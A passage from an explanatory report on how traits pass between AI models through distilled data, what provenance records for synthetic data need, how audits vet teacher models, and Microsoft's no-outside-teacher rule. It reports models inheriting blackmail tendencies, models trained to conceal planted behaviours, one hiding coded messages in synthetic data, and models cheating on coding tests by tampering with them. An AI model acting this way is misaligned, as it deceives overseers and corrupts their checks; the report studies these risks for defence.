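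Another chain started from the worst of the eight teachers, which had only 444 usable lists, and the preference disappeared at the first step. The small amount of data seems to be the main reason, so a chain can break at any step that passes on little text. Students trained on 444 lists from one of the successful teachers mentioned owls in 3.9 per cent of answers, compared with 36.7 per cent for a student trained on all of that teacher's lists and 2.5 per cent for the original model on the same questions.

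Real chains also differ from the ones Vo and colleagues tested, because a model usually learns from several teachers at once, often from other companies. Vo and colleagues don't know whether mixing teachers would dilute a trait, and every model in their chains has the same base. The evidence that traits cross between model families through ordinary answers covers only single steps from teacher to student.

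Work on traits that are visible in the text has found broadly similar results. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery of users, misalignment and a gushing mystical tone. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each model's unfiltered answers to questions about personal dilemmas. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

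Most traits faded or held steady. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the mystical tone stayed about constant, and in some runs it lasted for all 20 rounds tested. Traits rarely grew, and when models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait gained 15 points or more in 12 of 270 runs. Small changes in training could also prevent growth. A superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples of it but vanished when it was trained on 26. Models whose trait did grow tended to become incoherent, and one wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

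The exception was *direct preference optimisation*, in which a model trains on pairs of answers to favour one and avoid the other. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, and continued each round from the latest weights. Traits then grew reliably, and the text stayed mostly coherent, although the sentences got shorter. When they restarted from the original weights each round, the growth mostly disappeared. A restarted model only learns to imitate its predecessor, and does so imperfectly, while a model that keeps its weights moves further in the same direction each round. These experiments were small, using Qwen and Llama models and at most a few thousand examples, but they suggest that a link through weights is more concerning than a link through data alone.

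### Ancestors that nobody listed

Tracing a chain backwards depends on documentation, which soon runs out. Olmo 3 is a favourable case because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), names the models used to produce most of the 2.3 million examples that trained the smaller version to reason before answering. QwQ-32B wrote the answers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety. GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases used to decide which programs to keep. The developers also deleted examples that mentioned other AI companies. This makes sense because a model should know its own name, but it removes the clearest sign of which model wrote the text.

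Tracing the lineage one step further back is hard because the report does not cover what QwQ-32B and R1 were trained on, and *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) classes both the Qwen and DeepSeek families as only partially open. For many purposes this gap doesn't matter. Google DeepMind did not need to know anything about a model's own teachers to show that date confusion and blackmail depended on which model wrote the answers. The gap would matter if an older model had passed R1 a habit that nobody has tested for.

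*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from published papers. Its map of Olmo 3 has 681 entries, 163 of them models. The longest chains across all 15 maps are nine steps long, but the real chains go further because the tracing stopped whenever it reached a website, a commercial model service or another large general-purpose model. Fourteen of the 15 maps include ancestors whose identity is unknown.

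Their map also shows how a careful developer can lose track of a model's lineage. The Olmo 3 team avoided training directly on Llama's output because of Meta's licence. But Llama 3.1 had rewritten the problems in a mathematics dataset called Big-Math, a second dataset borrowed prompts from Big-Math, and Olmo 3 took prompts from that second dataset. This is probably a weak route for inherited traits, since fine-tuning usually teaches a student to produce the answers and not the prompts. Still, a rule about immediate teachers did not keep Llama out of the lineage.

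Adhikesaven and colleagues automated the tracing with an AI agent that reads papers, model descriptions and code. The main paper for DR Tulu, a research assistant from the same institute, names OpenAI's models as the source of its training data. An appendix mentions more data from a tool called ScholarQA, and the tool's code shows it uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. In several cases the agent found ancestors the original developers had not known about. Across four open releases, 350 confirmed links came from models that wrote, filtered or otherwise processed training data, and only 28 came from inherited weights. Links through data often leave little or no trace in the finished model, so outsiders need documentation to find them. The researchers call their graphs of these links a lower bound because they contain only what somebody disclosed.

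Text from a web crawl may not disclose which model wrote it. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes reasoned as if it had instructions to protect Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from an earlier experiment on deceptive behaviour, and dismiss concerns about animal welfare. Anthropic found that about 150,000 published transcripts of that experiment were in the new model's pretraining data, without the system prompts that explained the fiction. According to Hong and colleagues, an older model, Claude 3, had generated them. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts changed the model's behaviour more widely. It fixed most of the problem by training on the same prompts with responses based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the transcripts had not influenced. It now adds machine-readable markers to such files so that developers can exclude them.

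The source was fairly easy to identify because the transcripts named a peculiar company and used an unusual format. If a model picked up a habit from text with no visible connection to that habit, an investigator would have no such clues.

### Which models a recall would reach

Recalls are where older ancestors matter most. Take five invented models, with arrows pointing from each source to the model that used it:

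```
A --answers--> B --answers--> D <--answers-- E
               |
               +--weights--> C
```

Model B trained on model A's answers. Another team made C by continuing to train B's weights. D trained on a mixture of answers from B and E. E trained only on text that people wrote and selected.

Suppose someone proves that A has a harmful trait. To find every model that might be affected, the developer follows the arrows forwards from A, then from each new model they reach. The arrow from A leads to B, and the arrows from B lead to C and D. No arrows leave C or D, so the search ends with B, C and D. E is connected to D but isn't on the list, because no path leads from A to E. For a large graph, the developer would run this search as a database query, as Adhikesaven and colleagues do with theirs.

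A model on the list could have picked up the trait, but may not have. If the trait passes through a set of answers half the time, B has a 50 per cent chance of having it and D about 25 per cent. C's risk is close to B's, because C started from B's weights and would have needed further training to lose the trait. Testing B could rule out the trait in C and D too, but only if the test were good enough. A test with an empty system prompt would have missed the owl preference in a model that went on to pass it to its students.

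The repairs differ as well. D's developer can keep E's answers, replace B's and train again. C's developer has to start from other weights.

The list also depends on what the arrows record. If A had chosen which human-written texts E trained on, the graph would need an arrow from A to E. A missing arrow hides more models the closer it is to the source. If B's developer bought the answers from a supplier and never learned that A wrote them, a search from A would find no models, and nobody would check B, C or D.

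## What a provenance record for synthetic data has to contain

A search that starts from model A finds B, C and D only if someone recorded the links between them and identified each model precisely enough for two entries about the same model to match. The record also has to tell a developer which teacher to test and under what conditions. Experiments on subliminal learning are a good guide to what to record, because the teacher in them usually differs from an ordinary model in only one respect, and the record has to include that difference.

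### The exact model

A model's name is a poor identifier because developers reuse names for updated versions and anyone can rename a copy. A record can instead identify the weights by a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents (32 bytes in the common SHA-256 scheme). Changing a single weight changes the hash. A developer who learns that certain weights are faulty can search every record for their hash, whatever name each team gave them.

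A hash can't show that two models are similar. Storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, changes the hash but often barely changes the behaviour, so the record of the smaller copy needs a link to the original. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, which explains how to describe models in a standard format for listing software components, advises developers to include such conversions in a model's ancestry, along with fine-tuning and adapters.

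When the teacher runs on another company's servers, the developer cannot hash its weights. The best substitute is the provider's dated version identifier and the time of each request. If the provider later discloses when it replaced one version with another, the developer can use the times to tell which model wrote which text.

The record needs a separate entry for any adapter. LoRA stores its changes in a small separate file, so the hash of the original weights is the same for a clean teacher and a tampered one. Even a little tuning can matter. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 2,500 examples to answer in French when a question contained a woman's name, then had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists answered in French on 20.2 per cent of questions containing women's names that were absent from the teacher's training data. A record listing only "Qwen3.5-9B"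 would not have shown that the teacher had been fine-tuned.

The same experiment gives a reason to record the form and amount of the output. A student trained to copy the teacher's probabilities picked up the habit from 90,000 rows. A student trained only on sampled text first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, from a dataset 50 times as large. Mansurov and colleagues found that a backdoor did not pass through sampled text, but they may have used too little of it.

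Knowing the base model helps a developer decide which students to test first. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on number lists from OLMo teachers that preferred cats, dogs or tigers, the students named the animal less often than the untouched Qwen did (5.2 against 10.1 per cent for dogs). OLMo students trained on Qwen teachers' lists also named the animal at rates close to or below those of the untouched OLMo. But a developer can't rule out transfer just because the bases differ. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining corpus, size and architecture, and it could be stronger in one direction than in the other.

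### The prompt, the source texts and the sampling settings

Vo and colleagues note that most studies of subliminal learning give the teacher its trait through a system prompt or a steering vector instead of fine-tuning. The teacher's weights in those studies are identical to a clean model's, so the record needs to include the full system prompt and any vector that the developer added to the model's activations.

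A label such as "prefers owls" can't replace the full text of the teacher's prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that experiments with owl-loving teachers can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept of owls. If it is only the concept, a teacher that hates owls could have much the same effect. The student may also acquire a related trait instead, as Zhao and Zhong found, so the record has to identify the teacher and not only list its known traits. With the exact prompt, a developer can also rerun the teacher as it was and compute the preference gap of its answers.

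The record should also include everything else in the teacher's input, such as user prompts, worked examples and any documents inserted into the prompt. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, warn that synthetic text can contain near-copies of the real records behind it. They recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the output, and call lineage tracking a critical component that earlier work discussed too little. The differential privacy guarantee is a property of the procedure, so nobody can confirm it by reading the text.

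Two settings control how a model picks each token. *Temperature* rescales the probabilities, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. *Top-p* discards the least probable tokens, so a value of 0.95 keeps the smallest set that covers 95 per cent of the probability. *Beyond Owls* used 1 for both, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owl prompt raises the chance of "087" from 3 to 4 per cent while another token has a 40 per cent chance. At temperature 0 the teacher won't pick "087" with or without the prompt, so its lists can't carry that difference.

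### Models that scored, selected or rewrote the text

Any model that scored, selected or rewrote the text needs an entry as detailed as the one for the model that wrote it, because a model can pass on a trait through its choices alone. The entry for a model that judged the text has to identify that specific model as well as describe its preferences. Kim and Choi gave several judges the same preference but built some of them from different data or on a different model. The judges built differently favoured different strings, and the researchers detected no transfer from them. A recall of affected data therefore has to search for the particular judge, not every judge with the same preference.

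Rejected examples are also worth keeping. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a tool for generating synthetic data, notes that seed identifiers, prompts, validation scores and dropped examples are often as useful during development as the final data. In the deletion experiment by Dang and colleagues, the number of rejected plans was a warning sign about the teacher that was missing from the cleaned file.

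*CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool that already attaches a record to every example it generates. The tool also keeps the raw response when it can't parse an answer. Its example configuration names the judge as "openai/gpt-4o", with no dated version. The tool removes the reasoning that some models write before their answers, and a record should list that step like any other filter.

### A sample record and a recall

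The record below describes an invented dataset, S2, which model B wrote and model D trained on. The hashes appear in shortened form.

```
dataset          S2, version 1
data file        sha256 9c41...e7d0, 18,204 rows
output form      sampled text, no token probabilities

writer           model B
  base weights   sha256 5b7e...03aa
  base model     Heron-7B
  adapter        sha256 a19d...c418 (LoRA, rank 16)
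  run by         the developer, on its own servers
  steering       none

context
  system prompt  "You are a careful assistant. Answer briefly."
  user prompts   sha256 77f2...1b9e
  documents      none
sampling         temperature 1, top-p 1, random seed 314
generated        11 to 14 March 2026
code             commit 4de8...a650

judge            model J, sha256 e03c...92f1
  prompt         "Score this answer from 1 to 10 for clarity."
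  rule           keep scores of 7 or more
rewriter         none
format filter    version 3

counts           25,000 written
                  3,120 failed the format filter
                  3,676 scored below 7
                 18,204 kept
rejected rows    sha256 c5d0...48ab

parent records   model B: sha256 18ea...7c33
                 model J: sha256 f6b9...2d04
signed by        the data team, 15 March 2026
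```

The last entries point to the parents' records. B's record lists dataset S1, which model A wrote, so nobody has to copy A's details into S2's record. Each link is a hash, so it refers to one version of the parent's record, and anyone who corrects that record has to issue a new version. The signature lets others check who issued the record and whether anyone altered it later, but not whether its entries are true.

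To make the records searchable, the developer turns them into a table of links.

| Source | Link | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrote | S1 |
| S1 | trained | B |
| B | supplied weights for | C |
| B | wrote | S2 |
| J | scored | S2 |
| S2 | trained | D |
| E | wrote | S3 |
| S3 | trained | D |

Suppose that A turns out to have a harmful trait. This database query finds everything downstream of it:

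```sql
WITH RECURSIVE affected(item) AS (
  SELECT 'A'
  UNION
  SELECT link.target
  FROM link JOIN affected ON link.source = affected.item
)
SELECT item FROM affected;
```

The query starts with A and finds S1, then B, then C and S2, then D. Nothing leads out of C or D, so it stops and returns all six. A real database would use hashes instead of letters. The developers can now test the three models and block the two datasets from further use.

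If the faulty model is the judge, the developer replaces 'A' with 'J' and gets J, S2 and D. If S2's record named only the model that wrote it, the query would return only J. If the system prompt is faulty, the developer first searches the records for the prompt's text and then runs the query from each matching dataset. Storing only a hash of the prompt would make this search unreliable, since a single added space would change the hash and hide the match.

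### One record per dataset or one per example

One record for a whole dataset is enough if a single model wrote every example under the same conditions and the examples stay together. Otherwise each example needs a pointer to its record. For a billion examples, the space these pointers take up depends on how the developer stores them.

| What the developer stores | Space for one billion examples |
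|---|---|
| One 32-byte hash for the whole dataset | 32 bytes |
| A 4-byte number per example, pointing into a list of records | 4 GB |
| A 32-byte hash of the record per example | 32 GB |
| A hash of the record and a hash of the text per example | 64 GB |
| A full record of 2,000 bytes copied into every example | 2 TB |

If the average example has 2,000 bytes of text, roughly 500 tokens, the billion examples take up 2 TB and a 32-byte hash for each adds 1.6 per cent. But for a short number list such as "412, 533, 654", which is 13 bytes long, the hash takes more than twice as much space as the text. The 4-byte number takes less space, but it works only as long as the list of records stays with the data.

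Mixing data from different sources is the most common reason to record the source of each example. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model that screens text for attacks on AI systems. Its developers used a language model to write text in 5,300 of its 464,092 training rows, and they labeled every row with its source. If the model that wrote the text proved faulty, they could remove those 5,300 rows and keep the rest. With only one record for the whole file, they would have to drop or recheck about 88 times as many rows. The 5,300 rows include only text the team generated itself, and the paper counts changes inherited from borrowed sources separately.

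When models A and B write the same line, a program that removes duplicates keeps one copy, which needs both labels. If the program keeps only B's label, a search for A misses the line, and the developer underestimates how much of the file came from A.

Rewriting a text changes its hash, so the new version needs a link to the old one and an entry for the model that rewrote it. Developers can't rely on recovering this information later, because rewriting makes it hard to identify the particular model. In Armstrong's experiments, detectors could still distinguish generated text from the human comparison texts almost perfectly, so recording only that a model wrote the text saves the information that is easiest to recover.

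A link also needs a type. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) compares two histories of the same training example. In one, a source document led to the example. In the other, a different document led to it, and someone later attached the first document's label. If the label has no type, both histories leave identical files, so no later analysis can tell them apart. Chang and Zhu want separate link types for "generated from", "selected into", "trained on", "detected by" and "reviewed as", among others.

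### Whether existing formats have room for the model and its prompt

Several standards already describe data and software, so developers don't need to invent a format. They can judge each standard by whether it has a place to record the model that produced the data and the prompt it was given.

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM*, released in 2013, is the most general. It describes entities, the activities that create or use them, and the agents responsible. S2 would be an entity, the run that generated it an activity, and model B an agent. The system prompt would be another entity that the run used. PROV can also record the provenance of the record itself, using a mechanism called a bundle. It can therefore hold everything in the sample, but it is designed to work in any field and has no standard names for weights, adapters or prompts. Two companies could both follow it correctly and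 still be unable to search each other's records. Open Provenance's *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* lists the UK's official Gazette among PROV's users.

Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, adopted PROV's vocabulary in version 1.1. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets a developer attach provenance to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value, and strongly recommends hashes for the files of versioned datasets. One of its examples credits some labels to "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2" but doesn't identify the generator's weights or prompt, so it would not be enough for the recall in the previous example if someone had renamed the generator.

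NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires authors who submit datasets to include Croissant metadata files. It asks whether the data is partly synthetic and, if so, for "the seeds or prompts used or the synthetic data generator used". This wording lets authors give the prompts without naming the model. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but this is weak evidence that their provenance is recorded. According to NeurIPS, the main hosting platforms fill in only the core fields automatically, and authors must add the rest.

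SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. SPDX also has a profile for datasets. Its *Dataset* page requires each dataset to have a declared and a concluded licence, but a Linux Foundation guide lists the description of how the data was collected as optional. A developer could record the teacher model and its prompt in that description, but it is free text, which would be hard to search reliably. In January 2026 SPDX released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports updated AI and dataset profiles and an increase in relationship types from 59 to 76.

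CycloneDX 1.7 is the strictest format for describing models. OWASP CycloneDX shows how to identify a model by the exact version of its files, list its ancestors and describe each training dataset as a separate component. Its text-template property covers how a model formats a conversation, not the instructions a teacher received. A developer would have to store the teacher's instructions as a custom property, which Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* allows, with any name and value, for data that has no official field. Version 2.0, which OWASP CycloneDX announced for autumn 2026, should also attach the evidence, the time and the responsible party to each conclusion in a record. Ecma's approval is expected in December.

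| Format | Version | Producing model | Its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | 2013 | As a responsible agent | As a generic item that the process used |
| Croissant | 1.1 | As an agent, even for a single value | In the description of the generating process |
| SPDX | 3.0.1, with 3.1 in testing | In free text about data collection | In the same free text |
| CycloneDX | 1.7, with 2.0 announced | As a component with an exact version | As a custom property |

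Three other standards help with parts of the problem. OpenLineage records which data-processing jobs ran and which datasets each one read and wrote, so it works well for tracing links between datasets, but a developer has to add the prompt through an extension. The Data & Trust Alliance's provenance standards describe a dataset as a whole, including its issuer, licence and method of creation. C2PA attaches a signed history to individual media files such as photographs, which is more useful for a published image than for a billion rows of training text.

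Even careful documentation can name models and datasets ambiguously. In the CycloneDX guide, an example for a fine-tuned Llama model gives its ancestor's name but no version. Another example gives two different datasets the same name, "UltraFeed-back dataset". The exact identifiers beside the names differ, so a program could still tell the datasets apart.

Governments have begun to ask for the same kind of information. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) summarises guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners on the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. Those contents include hashes, model lineage and dataset provenance, although a record with much less detail than the sample above could meet the dataset provenance requirement.

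### What audits have found

The best-known early audit is a large 2024 study of dataset licences and attribution by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) say the study found widespread problems with licences and attribution in popular training sets, and that missing or ambiguous information made it hard to comply with the terms or reproduce the work.

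Documentation was still sparse in 2026. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Only 7.1 per cent declared any training dataset, and 29.6 per cent declared a base model. These figures may understate how well developers document popular models, because only 7.7 per cent of the models had received even one "like" and most are probably experiments that nobody else uses. In the same audit, 34.7 per cent of 3,338 datasets had no README, the file where uploaders normally explain how they made the data. No licence file was present for 96.5 per cent, though a dataset's page can state its licence without one.

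Earlier studies also found gaps within the documents. According to *ES-Trace* (2026), an analysis of 32,111 model descriptions found that uploaders were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) surveys medical research and concludes that few studies report the generator, prompt, temperature and filtering in enough detail to reconstruct their synthetic data. The appendix of *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* is a better example. It names the generator as Mistral-Instruct-7b-v0.1, gives prompt templates and a top-p of 0.95, and reports that the researchers dropped documents shorter than about 50 tokens.

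Chang and Zhu's October 2026 audit shows how records can look complete and still fail. They examined a private system that produces synthetic Japanese speech about patient handovers between care workers. People wrote 32 scenarios, and models turned them into notes, checklists, spoken dialogue and finally audio. The audit covered 113 clips, about an hour and a half of speech. Every clip had a unique identifier and links to its audio, transcript, notes and checklist, and the only gap the researchers found at this stage was an empty field in one note.

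The records were not complete enough to trace exactly what had produced each clip. They identified the generating models by names that could point to a newer version at any time. Individual clips had no entry for the version of the speech software or the code that made them. One model checked the dialogue using a prompt with no version number, so nobody could tell whether the prompt had changed between batches. Some clips in a merged file could not be matched to their scenarios, and a later batch had no record of an automatic speech-recognition check.

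The later part of the chain was much better documented. Two training runs had used the same 182 clips from a fixed version of the dataset, and the stored outputs of both matched the 39 clips set aside for testing. The developers could therefore tell which clips had trained a model, but not which version of which model had written them. The audit covers a single small system, so it can't show how common such gaps are elsewhere.

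## Vetting a teacher, and the rules companies set for distillation

A developer with a complete provenance record knows which model wrote a dataset and under what instructions, but still has to decide whether that model is acceptable as a teacher. A "vetted" teacher could mean a model from a company the developer trusts, a model that has passed tests for particular traits, or a model whose output the developer has also tried out by training a small student model on it. These kinds of vetting differ a lot in how much work they take and in what they miss.

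### Trusting the teacher's maker

Trusting the maker involves no testing by the developer, so it hardly counts as vetting. It has some value, because a large company usually tests its models before release and its users report faults afterwards. But the maker may have missed a fault or thought it harmless. Gemini 3 Flash picked up date confusion and a tendency to blackmail from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same developer.

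The model that answers a developer's queries may also differ from the one the developer trusts. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026, US security agencies asked American AI companies to subtly alter their answers to users the companies strongly suspect of malicious distillation, without telling those users. If a provider mistakenly flagged one of an honest developer's accounts, the developer could test the normal model through another account and train on altered answers from the flagged one.

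### How often audits find planted traits

Some researchers have planted traits in models and measured how often an audit finds them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the 56 models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from chats in which Claude Sonnet showed it. All 56 were then trained not to admit to their behaviour.

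An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model without knowing which behaviour to look for. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. This tool had another model write many fragments of plain text, without the usual chat formatting, for the audited model to continue.

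The models that learned from Claude's chats were harder to audit than those that learned from documents. This is a problem for vetting teachers, because learning from another model's chats is distillation, and a teacher may well have acquired its own traits that way. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from chats and then received the stronger of two kinds of secrecy training. On these models, the success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

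The table shows how far a clean audit should lower a developer's suspicion that a teacher has a hidden trait, starting from 10 per cent. It assumes that the audit gives no false positives. If d is the chance that the audit detects a trait that is present, the remaining suspicion is 0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9).

| Audit | Chance of finding the trait (%) | Suspicion after a clean result (%) |
|---|---|---|
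| Average tool, hardest models | 22.2 | 8.0 |
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5 | 6.7 |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0 | 4.5 |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6 | 1.5 |

These success rates may understate how often audits of ordinary teachers would succeed, since nobody has trained those teachers to hide anything, and an agent built on a stronger model might do better. The rates also overstate success in other ways, because a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to work out which one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces in a model than a trait that develops more diffusely would.

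Success depends heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent detected an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. Another planted behaviour is to hide messages about AI welfare in the output, written as character codes, but the model does this only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. An auditor who just chats with the model may never see this. It therefore makes sense to test a teacher on the same kind of job it will do, with the same prompts, and to inspect what it writes.

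Tests work better when the developer knows which trait to look for. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* starts from examples of the suspected behaviour. The researchers screened 13 AuditBench models and tried the method on the seven that passed, and it worked on all seven. To pass, a model had to show its trait on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B did. The result therefore covers only traits that were already strong and distinctive. A faint trait, or one that the ordinary model partly shares, could be much harder to confirm, even if the developer has guessed it correctly.

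### Testing a trial student

A trial student is a small model that the developer trains on a sample of the teacher's output before using the whole dataset. It can reveal effects that no test of the teacher would, such as a trait that comes from the choice of prompts or from the model that scored the answers. In the open replication of Google DeepMind's experiment, it cost a few tens of dollars per teacher, which is cheap for model training.

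But the trial has to resemble the real training closely. Feng and colleagues found that whether a preference passes to the student can depend on the training method, and Dong and colleagues found that a trait can grow stronger with more examples. The student's model family matters too, so a trial with a small Llama is weak evidence about how a large Qwen will behave.

Someone also has to find the trait in the trial student, which brings back the problems of auditing. The chat-trained models in AuditBench are students with a known inherited behaviour, and auditors still missed it most of the time. The search is easier if the developer trains a second student on another teacher's answers to the same prompts and looks for differences between the two, as Google DeepMind did with its teacher swaps. The developer doesn't need a particular trait in mind, but a trait that both teachers share will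 not stand out. There seems to be no published estimate of how often trial students reveal planted traits, so it's hard to say how much this stronger vetting adds.

### Kinds of company rule

Few developers seem to publish a policy on which models may act as teachers, so most examples here come from what companies did.

The strictest rule allows no outside teachers at all. Microsoft follows it for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, at least as Microsoft defines a teacher.

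A looser rule allows only teachers on an approved list. The Allen Institute for AI came close to this by using a few named teachers for most of Olmo 3's reasoning data, but it avoided Llama because of Meta's licence, not because of traits Llama might pass on. A list based on licences can include a teacher with unwanted traits and exclude one without them.

A company can also allow outside teachers only for narrow tasks. CTGT's finance-only training with DeepSeek is an example. This rule limits how much text the outside teacher contributes and keeps it away from sensitive subjects, but it assumes that a trait stays within its subject. Tang and Yen's students picked up attitudes to harm from science and mathematics answers.

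Finally, a developer can reserve sensitive prompts for a trusted teacher and let other models answer the rest. Anthropic did something similar when it repaired Claude Opus 4 with answers based on an older Claude. This kind of rule has fairly good experimental support. In the open replication, a more honest teacher's answers to the questions about China prevented most of the student's denials. But the developer has to know which prompts are sensitive. For Gemini's date confusion, they were prompts that mentioned dates, which few people would have thought to include in advance.

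### Microsoft's rule against outside teachers

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft AI, Microsoft's in-house model group, announced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) states, "We don't distill from other labs." It argues that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", because an imitator is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. It adds that a company can't fully understand a model's behaviour without accounting for what shaped it, which is also much of the case for provenance records.

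According to its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens and used no text that it had generated with language models. It also tried to remove model-written text from what it collected, by scoring web pages with its own detector and dropping domains that staff found to be full of it. It left out open training datasets and the site Hugging Face, where people share many datasets of model-written answers. In some places a language model helped extract text from web pages, but it could only keep or delete passages, not write new ones.

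No detector catches all AI text, and the amount it misses depends on how much there was to start with. Going by the trend in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, about 16 per cent of crawlable pages contained AI text in September 2025, the cut-off for Microsoft's web pages. If a detector removed nine in ten of those and nothing else, about 2 per cent of the remaining pages would still contain some. The filters that Microsoft AI lists for its 7.4 trillion tokens of GitHub code look for files produced by build tools, but none checks for code that a person wrote with an AI assistant. The company says it tried to remove AI-generated content from all its sources.

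Outside models also helped choose the text. Microsoft AI used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to turn every web page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Classifiers built on those numbers scored the pages for qualities such as accuracy and educational value, and the company discarded the bottom 70 per cent of English pages. A larger Qwen3 model judged the quality of web pages about programming. Neither model wrote training text, so the claim about distillation still holds. But models can pass on a trait by selecting text, so a full provenance record would list both Qwen models.

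The risk from this use is probably small. In the experiments where selection passed on a trait, a deliberately biased model picked out the few examples that suited it best, whereas Microsoft used Qwen to judge quality broadly. Microsoft deserves some credit for naming the models, since that lets others assess the risk.

### What critics said about the web data

Most of the criticism of Microsoft's claims concerned licensing. At the launch, the developer and blogger Simon Willison wondered whether a companion coding model might be the first useful one that did not rely on unlicensed web text. After reading the technical report, Willison (2026) concluded that the data had "the same licensing problems" as other major models' data, because it includes a crawl of the public web. Microsoft began with about 1.2 trillion pages and kept 794 billion after removing blocked domains, adult content and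 similar material.

ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch* notes that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described a "commercially licensed data lineage" on stage, while the report describes a mixture of publicly available and licensed data. The launch post at first said that the company did not rely on "unlicensed or opaque data". By 8 June the word "unlicensed" had gone, and it is also missing from the August update, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), which came with the model's public preview. Both versions call the datasets traceable, but Microsoft AI does not publish the full list of datasets or suppliers, so its customers can't trace them. Whether an outsider could confirm the claim about distillation is a separate question.

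Licensing matters legally but has no direct bearing on inherited traits. A person may have written an unlicensed web page by hand, and a model may have written all of a licensed dataset. On the question of inheritance, the more important part of Microsoft's report is what happened after pretraining.

### Self-distillation

Bouchard (2026), in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, points out that Microsoft's claim is narrower than "no synthetic data". After pretraining, Microsoft used reinforcement learning, and several steps involved text or scores from models. A pipeline of language models generated more than 130,000 tasks for practising with software tools, and AI judges scored many kinds of answer. The description of that pipeline does not name the models.

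Microsoft also trained on its own models' answers, which it calls *self-distillation*. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts many problems during reinforcement learning.
2. The company collects the successful attempts, including the written reasoning, mostly from the later stages of the run.
3. It takes a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and fine-tunes it on about a million of these attempts.
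4. Reinforcement learning continues from the new copy.

The company used self-distillation to rescue training runs that had become unstable. Going back to a slightly earlier version often did not help, because the weights were damaged well before performance collapsed. Training clean weights on the model's written attempts carries the skill over. The company also used self-distillation to move skills from one pretrained model to its successor.

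A trait could pass from teacher to student the same way. Each round resembles a link in the chains that Vo and colleagues studied, in which a preference for owls lasted ten generations. In most rounds, the teacher and student share a base model. The amount of data also makes transfer more likely, since each of Microsoft's million attempts can run to thousands of words.

Microsoft's case differs in that its data is reasoning about real problems rather than random numbers, and reinforcement learning takes place between the rounds of self-distillation. Nobody has published a test for inherited traits in this model. Reinforcement learning might wash a trait out, or it might strengthen the trait if it helps the model earn rewards. Microsoft AI found its models cheating on programming tasks by looking up the published solution, searching a project's history for it, or tampering with the tests.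 It can filter out such attempts before self-distillation, but a content filter removes only the cheating that a person or program recognises.

The final model came from three teachers that Microsoft had trained separately from the same base. The company fine-tuned one student on answers from all three, in these proportions:

| Teacher's speciality | Share of examples (%) | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
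| Science, mathematics and coding | 56 | 89 |
| Software tasks with tools | 11 | 9 |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33 | 2 |

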